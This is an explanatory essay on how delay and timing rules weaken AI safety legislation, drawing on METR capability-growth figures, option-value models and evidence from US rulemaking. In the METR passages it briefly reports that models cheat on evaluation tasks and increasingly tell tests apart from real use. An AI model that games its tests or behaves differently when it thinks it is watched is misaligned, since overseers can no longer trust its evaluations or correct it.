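# Delay as a strategy against AI safety legislation, and the timing rules that can counter it

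## How long laws take and how fast AI changes

AI safety legislation puts duties on the people who build or use artificial intelligence systems, such as testing a powerful model before its release or reporting serious incidents to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest example, and California and New York passed narrower laws in 2025. Opponents can vote against such a law, but they can also use timing against it. A bill with majority support can run out of time before the legislature adjourns, a second law can push back the start of the first, and a legal power that needs renewal can lapse through inaction. In each case the rule loses some or all of its force without a vote on its merits.

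Delay weakens any law, but it does more damage when the thing the law covers changes quickly. Statutes take years to enact, and technology changes in the meantime, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) discusses it alongside an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody can predict a technology's harms well enough to regulate it sensibly, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is so widespread that it is hard to regulate. Neither idea includes numbers, and the numbers that do exist are much more limited for lawmaking than for AI.

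### The stages of a law

Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, while the European Commission drafts nearly all proposals for EU laws. Officials and lobbyists may argue over a draft for a year or more before anyone publishes it, with no public timetable.

During the next stage, passage, committees examine the text, and in most US legislatures two chambers must approve identical wording. Most bills fail at this stage, usually because a committee chair never schedules a vote or the session ends first. In the US, a bill that passes then goes to the president or a state governor for signature, which takes days or weeks. The prospect of a veto can add months before passage, because negotiators go back to revise the text.

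A law becomes part of the legal system on the day it enters into force, but its duties may not bind anyone until a later application date. Legislators often set that date a year or two after entry into force so that companies can prepare and officials can write technical standards. If the standards come late, companies can use that to argue for postponing the application date as well.

Enforcement needs a regulator with staff, money and powers, and a government can pass a strict law but delay appointing one. In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy and found a consensus that implementation and enforcement would matter more than technical detail for keeping AI rules useful as the technology changes. Hardly any of the 29 came from industry, so this is mostly the view of academics, think tanks and officials.

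Some laws also require a review after a few years, but officials can deliver it late, or deliver it on time and change nothing. Some laws have an expiry date, so their opponents only have to wait.

### What happens if nobody acts

In lawmaking, the default is what the law will be if nobody acts. A lease can have a default too. Suppose a tenant's lease ends on 30 June, and the tenant may stay another year only if the landlord agrees in writing by 31 May. The default is that the tenant moves out.

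The clause about 31 May is a timing rule. For laws, a timing rule governs when legislators may make a law, when it starts to apply, when officials must review it or when it ends. The landlord's consent is a veto point, a step at which one party can stop the process by refusing. The 31 May deadline is a temporal veto point, a moment or time limit at which inaction is enough to stop or weaken a measure. A landlord who wants the tenant out can leave the email unanswered, without refusing or giving a reason.

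If the clause instead renews the lease unless the landlord objects by 31 May, an unanswered email keeps the tenant in the flat, even though both people want what they wanted before.

Who gains from inaction depends on the stage a safety law has reached. Before the law passes, inaction leaves the old law in force, which usually suits the companies that the new duties would bind. Once legislators have fixed an application date, the duties begin on that date unless opponents assemble a majority to prevent it. If the law has an expiry date, supporters need a majority to keep it in force beyond that date.

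### How long laws take

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent figures. It reports that several enacted measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment. The study, by researchers at MIT FutureTech and elsewhere, analysed 684 US federal documents about AI, some enacted and some only proposed, with their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It mainly examines whether the documents cover the risks that worry experts, and the finding about duration appears in the discussion.

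The longest, at 664 days, was a section of a flood-monitoring act about a hydrology research fellowship that lists AI as a possible research topic. An act to train federal purchasing staff in AI took 445 days, and a section of an anti-trafficking act took 435. For comparison, Hung and colleagues point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

These figures are examples of how long enactment can take, and the study gives no average. The three provisions are small and fairly uncontroversial, and none puts a safety duty on an AI developer, so they don't show the normal speed of a contested rule. I would guess that well-funded opposition slows enactment, but the study has no data on this.

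The count also covers only bills that passed. A bill that never passes has no enactment date, so the figures leave out the most complete kind of delay. Many bills are missing for this reason. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a tracker with more than 150 federal AI bills from the 2023–2024 Congress alone, and every one that had not passed when that Congress ended lapsed.

These figures cover only the time from formal proposal to enactment. They leave out the drafting beforehand and the wait afterwards for the law to apply and for a regulator to be working. For example, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to start later still. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about halfway between the proposal and the Act's entry into force.

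### How fast AI changes

The usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent has a given chance of success, normally 50%. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve of success against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and the agent often finishes them much faster than a human does.

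METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later used a larger set of tasks and found a faster pace for recent models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

The newest measurement is METR's, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

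If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{L/D}$ during a delay of $L$ months. The EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties by 16 months. At the old rate of $D = 7$, that is enough time for about 2.3 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of about 5. At $D = 4$, it is enough time for four doublings, and the factor is 16. The table also includes the 664 days that the hydrology fellowship took.

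| Doubling time | Growth over 16 months | Growth over 664 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's estimate of March 2025) | 5 times | 9 times |
| 129 days (models since 2023, earlier task set) | 14 times | 35 times |
| 4 months (round figure) | 16 times | 44 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 22 times | 67 times |

Halving the doubling time $D$ squares the factor, so the statistical uncertainty in the 129-day estimate alone means the factor for 16 months could be anywhere between about 8 and 26.

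If legislators write a rule for systems that can do a week's work and it takes effect 16 months later, then at $D = 4$ it will first apply to systems that can do sixteen weeks' work. The capability gap is the difference between what AI systems can do now and what they could do when legislators wrote the rule in force.

### What the factor does and does not measure

A factor of 16 in task length does not mean 16 times the danger. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes, METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, and its tasks come only from programming and AI research. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the danger from an autonomous system depends on several things besides capability, including how much it can do without approval, what it has access to, and how good the safeguards are. They compare the growth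 of capability with the growth of society's means of controlling it. If capability grows faster, the gap between the two widens, but the safeguards may still be more than adequate, while a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. The factor of 16 therefore shows how much AI advanced while a rule was delayed, but someone still has to assess whether that advance made it dangerous.

The type of rule matters too. Dickinson, a law professor, thinks lawmakers should mostly avoid writing laws for particular technologies. On this view, general law on fraud, negligence and contract already covers new tools, while a statute written early can lock in mistakes that agencies find too slow and risky to correct because rulemaking has accumulated so much procedure. This argument has some merit. A ban on fraud does not go out of date when models can do longer tasks, but a rule that names a technical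 quantity, such as an amount of computing power, can. However, general law mostly acts after someone has suffered harm, and duties such as pre-release testing are meant for harms that people want to discover before anyone suffers them.

METR's test tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR describes them as "cleaner" than real jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can check the answer. The November update included some tasks that lack these features. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

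The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores to METR's scale were 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw internally and 41 times longer than those Google saw. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026. This evidence counts more against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, but it also affects the arithmetic above. If the horizon for real work doubles more slowly, AI advances less during a 16-month delay than the table suggests.

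AI progress is also getting harder to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and it endorsed neither estimate.

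Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a plausible systematic error could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This supports using $2^{L/D}$, which depends on the doubling time but not on the horizons. The doubling time could still be off if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

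The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a subtler problem, which is that multiplying a time horizon by the same factor doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore took little improvement in AI.

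There are reasons to expect the trend to speed up and reasons to expect it to slow down. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three metrics, but these mostly measured programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and training is easy. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which points the other way, examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly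 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, says AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at a steady pace or accelerate dramatically up to 2030. A legislator who sets an application date two years away does so without knowing which of these will happen.

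## What strategic delay is, and when waiting is the better choice

Uncertainty about how fast AI will advance is a common reason for asking legislators to wait, and sometimes a good one. But a company that just wants a rule to start as late as possible can give the same reason. To tell the two requests apart, legislators need to ask what the extra time is for.

Strategic delay means seeking a later date because the delay itself is valuable, whatever reason the person gives for it. The test is whether the person would still want the later date if the stated reason disappeared. If a company asks for six more months because its testing software isn't ready, and the software arrives tomorrow, it would drop the request unless it was delaying strategically, in which case it would find another reason.

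Honest waiting differs from strategic delay because the person wants something that time will bring, such as a test result, and sees the lost months as a drawback. An under-resourced agency wants to act now but lacks the staff, money or data. An open opponent says that the rule is bad and votes against it, which gives supporters an argument to answer. In practice these motives mix, and a trade association may need a missing standard and also be pleased that it is missing.

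### Four questions about a request for more time

Outsiders can't see motives, but they can look at conduct.

- **Does the reason name a condition that would end the delay?** "Until the standards body publishes the test method" names one. "Until the technology matures" doesn't, because nobody can say on which day that happens.
- **Is anyone working to meet the condition?** There should be people with a budget and a due date.
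- **Does the request come back when the date nears?** Projects run late, so one extension means little. A second request with a new reason is more suspicious than a second request with the old one.
- **Who gains meanwhile?** This is weak evidence alone, since almost every delay benefits somebody who never asked for it.

A real case from California does fairly well on these questions. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and asked three experts to lead a report on how to govern such models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June, and Newsom signed a narrower law that autumn. Still, the companies that had opposed SB 1047 gained a year without the duties it would have imposed.

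Some requests for delay are harder to judge. Suppose a law requires AI companies to report serious incidents from 1 January, in a standard format that a committee hasn't finished writing. In October an association of AI companies asks for a year's postponement. The reason is true, it names a condition (the unfinished format), and this is the first request. However, the association's members hold six of the committee's ten seats, and the committee has met twice in a year, so the group asking for the delay can also keep the format unfinished.

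That looks strategic, but it could be neglect, since committee work is dull and companies may have sent people with no time for it. A legislator can learn more by offering to let companies report by ordinary email until the format exists, instead of granting the year. A company whose only difficulty was the format has little reason to refuse. The EU's late technical standards for the AI Act led to a real dispute of this kind.

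Suppose a health regulator must write testing rules for AI systems that decide which hospital patients doctors see first. It has missed two deadlines and is asking for a third extension, and the makers of these systems benefit each time. This looks worse than the association's request. But the regulator has twice advertised for three engineers, and every candidate turned the job down because of the salary. The cause is slow capacity, so the people to question are those who set the regulator's budget. If a budget committee keeps refusing to raise the salary because its members want the rules late, the delay is strategic even though nobody at the regulator wants it.

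Agencies can also use lack of capacity as an excuse for inaction. Shapiro (2019), in *Rulemaking Inaction*, cites a 2017 count of 67 deregulatory actions by US agencies and three regulatory ones. He writes that the agencies could defend the absence of new protective rules as priority-setting, because they were too busy deregulating, and that existing administrative law appears to require courts to accept this defense.

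### The argument that delay weakens AI safety

The general case against delay has four premises:

1. AI systems become more capable while a rule waits.
2. Until the rule applies, the default benefits the companies it would bind.
3. Opponents can use the extra time to dilute the rule.
4. Nobody can recover what the delay costs.

Growth in capability is the best documented of these premises, but it also makes early rules go out of date. A rule written for this January's systems will be equally out of date next January whether or not it has been in force all year. Capability growth is therefore a stronger argument for rules that officials can update than for early rules. Early action does help with updating, because a regulator that has received a year of incident reports knows more about what to change. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators provide a way to change the numerical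 threshold at which a duty starts, or to replace the measure behind it.

One objection to the premise about the default is that general law still covers companies that no AI statute binds, as Dickinson argues, and some US states have their own AI rules. Delay can also hurt businesses. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, notes in *Statement #18* (2013) that stalled rules can leave regulated industries uncertain. A company that prepared for the original date has also spent money that its slower rivals saved. Companies therefore don't all gain equally from delay, which suggests that requests for it will come mostly from those that haven't prepared.

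Strict laws have often weakened over time. Lazarus (2009), in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change*, writes that later amendments, limited budgets, restrictions attached to spending bills, slow rulemaking and non-enforcement can leave a strict environmental law with very little effect. But supporters can also use the extra time to fix drafting errors or wait for a friendlier legislature. Delay can even get a strict rule passed. Fagan, in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, discusses the proposal that lawmakers who won't accept a difficult reform today may accept one that takes effect later. Whether time weakens a rule therefore depends on which side is better organised during the wait. Companies that face a specific cost usually organise more easily than members of the public who each face a small risk.

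People disagree most about the premise that the loss is permanent. Many losses from delay aren't. A testing duty that starts 16 months late can still cover systems released earlier, unless the law exempts them, and courts can award compensation for some harms. Bad laws can also be hard to undo. However, once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Bommasani and colleagues say that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases possibly irreversible harms, and that experts disagree about how likely these are. If the harms are reversible, legislators can weigh the limited damage from delay against what they learn by waiting, but learning about irreversible harms afterwards is much less useful.

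### The case for waiting

Waiting has value when a lawmaker is about to commit resources that can't be recovered. Economists call this the option value of waiting, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy later. Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* summarises a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues that applies the idea to legislation. In the model, lawmakers delay to the extent that the costs of lawmaking are unrecoverable, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is rising over time, and its immediate benefits are small.

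AI legislation meets the first of these conditions, since officials can't recover the years they spend on a failed rule, and companies can't recover what they spend complying with it. The condition about rising value is less intuitive. If a harm is small now but will be large in three years, waiting a while does little damage, as long as the rule is ready before then. Enactment takes time, which limits how long lawmakers can wait.

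The condition about certainty is the doubtful one for AI. Parisi's model favors waiting because lawmakers know more later, which may not be true of AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Reliable testing before release has also become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. If this continues, a legislature could wait two years and find more powerful systems but no better evidence about them.

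David Collingridge, who set out the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. Depending on the case, that can mean delaying a rule or delaying the technology, though people often use the dilemma as an argument for waiting to regulate.

Bocconi University's *When to Step in* describes an economic model of a similar choice, by Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren, in which regulators can either approve an activity in advance or allow it and step in later. Allowing it first works best when regulators can learn by watching and can easily reverse the activity. The threat of later intervention also encourages firms to behave well, though it can deter useful projects. But firms can deliberately make reversal harder, for example by integrating two platforms after a merger. Ottaviani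 and Wickelgren suggest favouring advance approval in digital markets, where uncertainty is high and activities are hard to reverse.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, makes the most developed political argument for waiting. He has called for a "learning period" in which Congress would pause new AI-specific rules for some years. He argues that nobody yet knows which AI harms will be serious, that hundreds of state bills could create conflicting duties that small developers can't afford to meet, and that general laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products apply in the meantime. The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws drew on this idea.

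The argument is reasonable about costs, since complying with fifty different laws is harder for a startup than for Google. It is weaker on how the learning would happen, because companies hold most of the information about their own models, and Bommasani and colleagues describe the industry as systematically opaque in key areas. They recommend rules that produce evidence, such as publication requirements, whistleblower protections and reporting of harmful incidents. A pause that also covered those rules would stop much of the learning. The term "learning period" has a precedent in spaceflight. In 2004 Congress largely barred federal safety rules for the people on board commercial spacecraft until 2012, and it has since extended the bar several times, most recently to 2028.

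### A worked example

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that costs $100 million to set up, and nobody can recover the money if the rule proves useless. Experts think there is a 50% chance that the harm it targets is real. If the harm is real, the rule prevents $4 million of harm a month, and legislators look five years ahead. A study will settle the question in 12 months.

If the legislature acts now, the expected gain is $0.5 \times 4 \times 60 - 100 = 20$. If it waits for the study, it pays for the rule only if the harm is real, and the rule then has 48 months to work. The expected gain is then $0.5 \times (4 \times 48 - 100) = 46$, so waiting is better by 26. Waiting has a 50% chance of saving the 100 that the rule costs, for an expected saving of 50, and a 50% chance of allowing 12 more months of harm at 4 a month, for an expected loss of 24.

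Now let the harm start at 4 and grow by a fraction $g$ each month. Waiting still saves 50, but the expected harm during the 12 months rises to

$$0.5 \times 4 \times \frac{(1+g)^{12}-1}{g}$$

This reaches 50 when $g$ is about 12.6%, a rate at which the harm doubles in just under six months. If the harm grows faster than that, the legislature should act now.

| The harm doubles every | Expected harm during the wait | Expected saving from the wait | Better choice |
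|---|---|---|---|
| (no growth) | 24 | 50 | Wait |
| 12 months | 34 | 50 | Wait |
| 7 months | 44 | 50 | Wait |
| 4 months | 74 | 50 | Act now |

The doubling times of 7 and 4 months are close to METR's estimates for task length, but nobody has measured the doubling time for harm from AI, and it could be much longer or shorter.

The cost of the rule matters as much as the growth of the harm. If the rule costs 40, waiting saves only 20. That is less than the 24 of harm even if the harm doesn't grow, so the legislature should act immediately. This is a reason to treat a cheap duty to report incidents differently from an expensive licensing system, even if both address the same risk.

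The length of the wait also matters. If harm is constant, each month of waiting causes an average loss of 2, so waiting is no longer worthwhile after 25 months. A legislature that plans to wait one year and then grants two one-year extensions loses 72 to save 50.

If nobody carries out the study, waiting saves nothing. After 12 months the legislature faces the same 50% chance, with only 48 months left for the rule's benefits to outweigh its burdens. The expected gain has fallen from 20 to −4, so a legislature that sticks to its five-year horizon will drop a rule that was worth passing a year earlier. It is therefore important to ask whether anyone is working to meet the stated condition.

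Some dangers arrive as a single crisis instead of a monthly loss, and Fagan and Khan model this case. The crisis may come at any time, and it becomes likelier as time passes. Let $K$ be the cost of the rule, $V$ the value it would protect in a crisis, $r$ the annual interest rate, and $h$ the chance per year that the crisis arrives, given that it hasn't yet. Putting the rule off for a year saves the interest on its cost, $rK$. The price is a chance $h$ of losing $V$, although in that case lawmakers never pay $K$. The best moment to act is when the two are equal:

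$$h = \frac{rK}{V-K}$$

For a rule that costs 100 and protects 1,100, with interest at 5%, this gives $5/1000$, so lawmakers should act as soon as the annual chance of the crisis reaches 0.5%. Lawmakers in this model learn nothing by waiting. If they learned something, as in the study example, waiting would be worth more and the threshold would be higher.

Fagan and Khan also allow for people's reactions to the announced date. People invest more in precautions the sooner they expect the rule, so the best date is earlier than it would be if they didn't react. But the model assumes that citizens and lawmakers want the same outcome, and strategic delay happens when they don't.

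### Who pays for the wait

The 12-month wait in the example is the better choice on average, but the average doesn't show how the gains and losses are divided. If the harm turns out to be real, the people it affects lose 48 during the year, while the companies that would have paid for the rule keep their money for another 12 months. A company that expects to benefit in this way has a reason to ask for the wait whatever the study is likely to find.

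*Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner, 2007) argues that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines how soon the benefits come, and so which private groups, citizens and officials gain or lose. If two versions of a law differ only in their start dates, one can still be worth much more to an industry than the other.

Gersen and Posner also explain why legislatures bind themselves with timing rules. One purpose is to reduce agency problems, which arise when people who act for others pursue their own interests instead. For example, a legislator seeking re-election may prefer a law whose benefits come before the election and whose costs come after it. The other purpose is to counter bad collective deliberation, such as when a chamber passes a law in a panic. A required waiting period helps against panic, so their theory supports some kinds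 of delay.

*Optimal Timing of Legal Intervention* (Luppi and Parisi 2009), a reply to Gersen and Posner in the *Harvard Law Review*, is about the best time for a law to intervene and the role of timing rules. Parisi's earlier option-value model addresses when delay is best for society overall, whereas Gersen and Posner examine how timing divides the gains and losses. Legislators need both analyses, because a delay can be good for society overall and still be unfair to the people who bear the risk during it.

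### Evidence that delay can be political

The clearest measurements of strategic delay come from laws unrelated to AI. The US Endangered Species Act protects a species only after the Fish and Wildlife Service adds it to an official list, and the Service must decide on scientific grounds, without considering economic costs. In *Waiting to Be Protected under the Endangered Species Act*, Ando (1999) tested whether landowners and environmental groups nevertheless influenced how long the decision took.

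In the working-paper version, *Delay on the Path to the Endangered Species List* (1997), Ando studied species that were candidates for listing or formally proposed for it between 1990 and 1994. She used duration analysis, which estimates the chance that a wait will end on a given day if it hasn't ended already, so she could include species that were still waiting when the data stopped. The Service withdrew only 6 of the 563 proposals, but completed waits ranged from 154 to 1,183 days, with an average of 461.

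| Change | Effect on the expected wait |
|---|---|
| One opposing comment from the public, instead of no comments | about 14 weeks longer (26%) |
| A public hearing | about 6 weeks longer (12%) |
| 200 opposing and 200 supporting comments | about 7 weeks longer (14%) |
| 1,000 opposing and 1,000 supporting comments | about 15 weeks shorter (40%) |

Opponents could therefore slow a listing with little effort, although supporters could overcome this if enough of them wrote in. Before a formal proposal, candidate species waited about 1.1 years longer if they lived in an area represented by a member of the responsible congressional subcommittee with a pro-land-use voting record, and about 2.6 years less if that member had a pro-environment record.

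Delay also changed outcomes. The longer a candidate species waited for a proposal, the more likely the Service was to send it back to an earlier stage. Landowners could cut trees or build before protection took effect. The Alabama sturgeon waited so long that people could no longer find it in its native rivers, and the Service dropped the proposal because it presumed the fish extinct.

Ando's study shows that public pressure affects timing, but it can't show why officials responded. An opposing comment may raise a real scientific objection that takes weeks to check, and waiting to check it would be honest, so Ando treats the agency as a black box. The subcommittee results may also reflect pressure from local residents, since the effect largely disappears at the later stage, where she could measure comments directly.

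The Service's capacity also affects how quickly it lists species. A later study, *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing*, found that larger budgets raised the number of species listed each year from 1983 to 2014. Government policy, which tracked the presidential administration, still made a difference after the study accounted for budgets. Congress set a two-year statutory timeline for listing in 1982, but many species waited far longer, according to an analysis of 1,338 species reported in Mongabay's *Endangered species often wait 12 years or more to be listed* (2016).

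Political scientist Rachel Potter's research on federal agencies in general suggests that a rule's supporters may use delay as well as its opponents. In a 2017 article, which she summarises in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, she analysed the pace of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency writing them, and she reports that the rules' complexity doesn't explain the pattern. Potter's explanation is that agencies slow their own rules down until the politics improve, and hurry when conditions are good. An official who wants a strong AI rule might therefore delay it to keep it away from a hostile Congress.

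Strategic delay is risky because the politics may not improve. It also makes it hard to tell from a rule's slowness who wanted the delay. The Regulatory Review cites older research by Matt McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who argued that delay is deliberately built into the regulatory process, partly because legislators want it there.

Direct testimony about motives for delay is rare, and the best-known example concerns the White House in 2012. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important federal rules before agencies can issue them, normally within 90 days. Curtis Copeland examined these reviews for the Administrative Conference of the United States in 2013 and found that the average review took 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Before 2012, fewer than 10 reviews a year had taken more than six months,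 compared with 63 in the first half of 2013, according to his findings as quoted in the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholars*.

Copeland also held anonymous interviews with 14 people at 11 departments and agencies. According to Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013), several senior employees said that reviews slowed because of concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 election. They said their agencies had been told to hold such rules unless they were absolutely necessary, for example because of a court deadline. One rule on the safety of imported food was under review from November 2011 to July 2013. A rule to protect workers from silica dust, which damages the lungs, was also delayed, and workers remained exposed to the dust.

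A White House budget office spokeswoman replied that complex rules take time to get right. ACUS listed election worries alongside slower consultation between agencies and a shortage of OIRA staff. It also warned that the averages lag behind events, because a review counts only when it finishes. A rule that sat through 2012 and cleared in 2013 raises the 2013 figure. The 140-day average therefore partly reflects officials clearing an old backlog. This is consistent with a slowdown before the election but doesn't show the motive for it.

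The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that rulemaking usually speeds up markedly in presidential election years, whichever party is in power. Both findings could be true if agencies hurry most of their rules out before a possible change of president while the White House holds back the few that could cost votes, so the broader pattern doesn't settle the question. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that formal OIRA review takes up only a fraction of the time needed to make a rule.

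Official review times probably understate the delay. The Japan Times' *White House delayed rules before election* (2013), which carries a Washington Post investigation, reports that the White House told some officials not to submit proposals for up to a year. The 90-day clock starts only on formal submission, so average review times leave out these months. Some agencies told Copeland that they needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule at all, according to Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*. After submission, an agency head could request an extension with no time limit, and OIRA sometimes asked agencies to do so. ACUS recommended that agencies decide when to submit a rule, that the clock start then, and that after 180 days at most OIRA either explain the delay publicly or return the rule.

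## Legislative calendars as veto points

In 2012 the White House could hold back a rule because its review had no binding deadline. Legislatures do have a final date, when unfinished bills usually lapse, so opponents can defeat a bill by keeping it from a vote until then. That takes control of some part of the schedule, which is often easier to get than a majority.

### Why a full schedule favours delay

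In *La organización de las legislaturas democráticas*, a translation of a 2008 essay, Cox explains the advantage by imagining a legislature with almost no rules. A bill passes only if a member formally proposes it in a plenary session (a meeting of the whole chamber) and a majority votes for it. Every member has the same chance of making a proposal, and anyone may speak for as long as they like.

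Once members want to pass more bills than the hours allow, a bottleneck forms. One member can block a bill by talking, and nobody can make that member stop. Members therefore naturally bargain by delaying until the others meet their demands, and the chamber works more by unanimity than by majority. Members can't easily trade favours to get round this, because a promise to vote for someone's bill next month is easy to break.

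Cox argues that every busy legislature gets out of this situation by limiting ordinary members' power to delay and giving a few office-holders, such as committee chairs and ministers, special power over the agenda. Both changes are necessary, because a chair who can put a bill first on the schedule gains little if opponents can still talk without limit. His examples are the British House of Commons and the US House of Representatives in the nineteenth century, and France after 1958. These are selected cases that fit the theory but don't test it.

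These reforms leave fewer people with the power to delay a bill. Only a chair or a Speaker can still prevent a vote by leaving the bill off the schedule.

Döring, in *Parliaments and Majority Rule in Western Europe*, compared who decided what parliament debated in 18 countries, using the rules of the 1980s and questionnaires that specialists on each country filled in. In Britain and Ireland, on most days the government alone decided. In the Netherlands the chamber itself decided, and in most other countries party leaders jointly or the chamber's president did. Debate time could be very scarce even where the chamber was formally in charge. Individual members of the Swiss parliament proposed 426 motions between late 1987 and mid-1990, but only 35 reached the agenda.

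Governments that controlled the plenary agenda usually controlled other parts of the schedule too. Döring ranked the countries on each power and measured how closely the rankings matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The ranking for control of the plenary agenda scored 0.57 against the ranking for control of committee timetables and 0.82 against the ranking for the power to cut off debate.

He also compared how long a bill could wait before it lapsed:

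| When an unfinished bill lapsed (1980s rules) | Countries |
|---|---|
| At the end of a session of a year or less | Britain, Denmark, Iceland |
| At the end of a parliamentary term of four or five years | Austria, Finland, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, Spain |
| Usually at the end of the term, but members could carry it over | Belgium, France, Portugal |
| Never, unless members voted it down | Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland |

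Döring suspected that governments whose bills lapsed quickly would have more control over the agenda to compensate. The rank correlation between the two was zero. With only 18 countries, he could have missed a modest link, but the result suggests that governments facing short deadlines don't necessarily have the agenda control to meet them.

His chapter also cites an international survey that found obstruction practically unknown in only three West European parliaments: the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Unfinished bills never lapsed in the Netherlands and Sweden, so opponents gained little by using up time. But bills did lapse in Norway, and a Swedish official credited the lack of obstruction to members' discipline, so custom may matter as much as the rule on lapsing.

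A government that controls the schedule also chooses when to introduce its bills. Zudenkova and co-authors studied more than 25,000 government bills from 11 parliamentary democracies. They propose that coalition ministers learn during the term whether their partner party will cooperate, and time later bills accordingly.

### The last week of a session

US state legislatures leave much of their work until the end of the session. In 2023, New Mexico's legislature had cleared 27 measures with less than a week to go and 387 by the last day, according to Governing's *Why Lawmakers Can't Get Their Act Together on Time*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution analysed 20 years of voting in Georgia and found that 17% of the legislature's actions fell on the final day, about seven times what an even spread over the session's 40 working days would give. *Over 40% of Illinois bills passed in last week of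 session*, from the Illinois Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that almost 400 bills passed in the 2026 session, including 140 in the final week and 21 after the midnight deadline.

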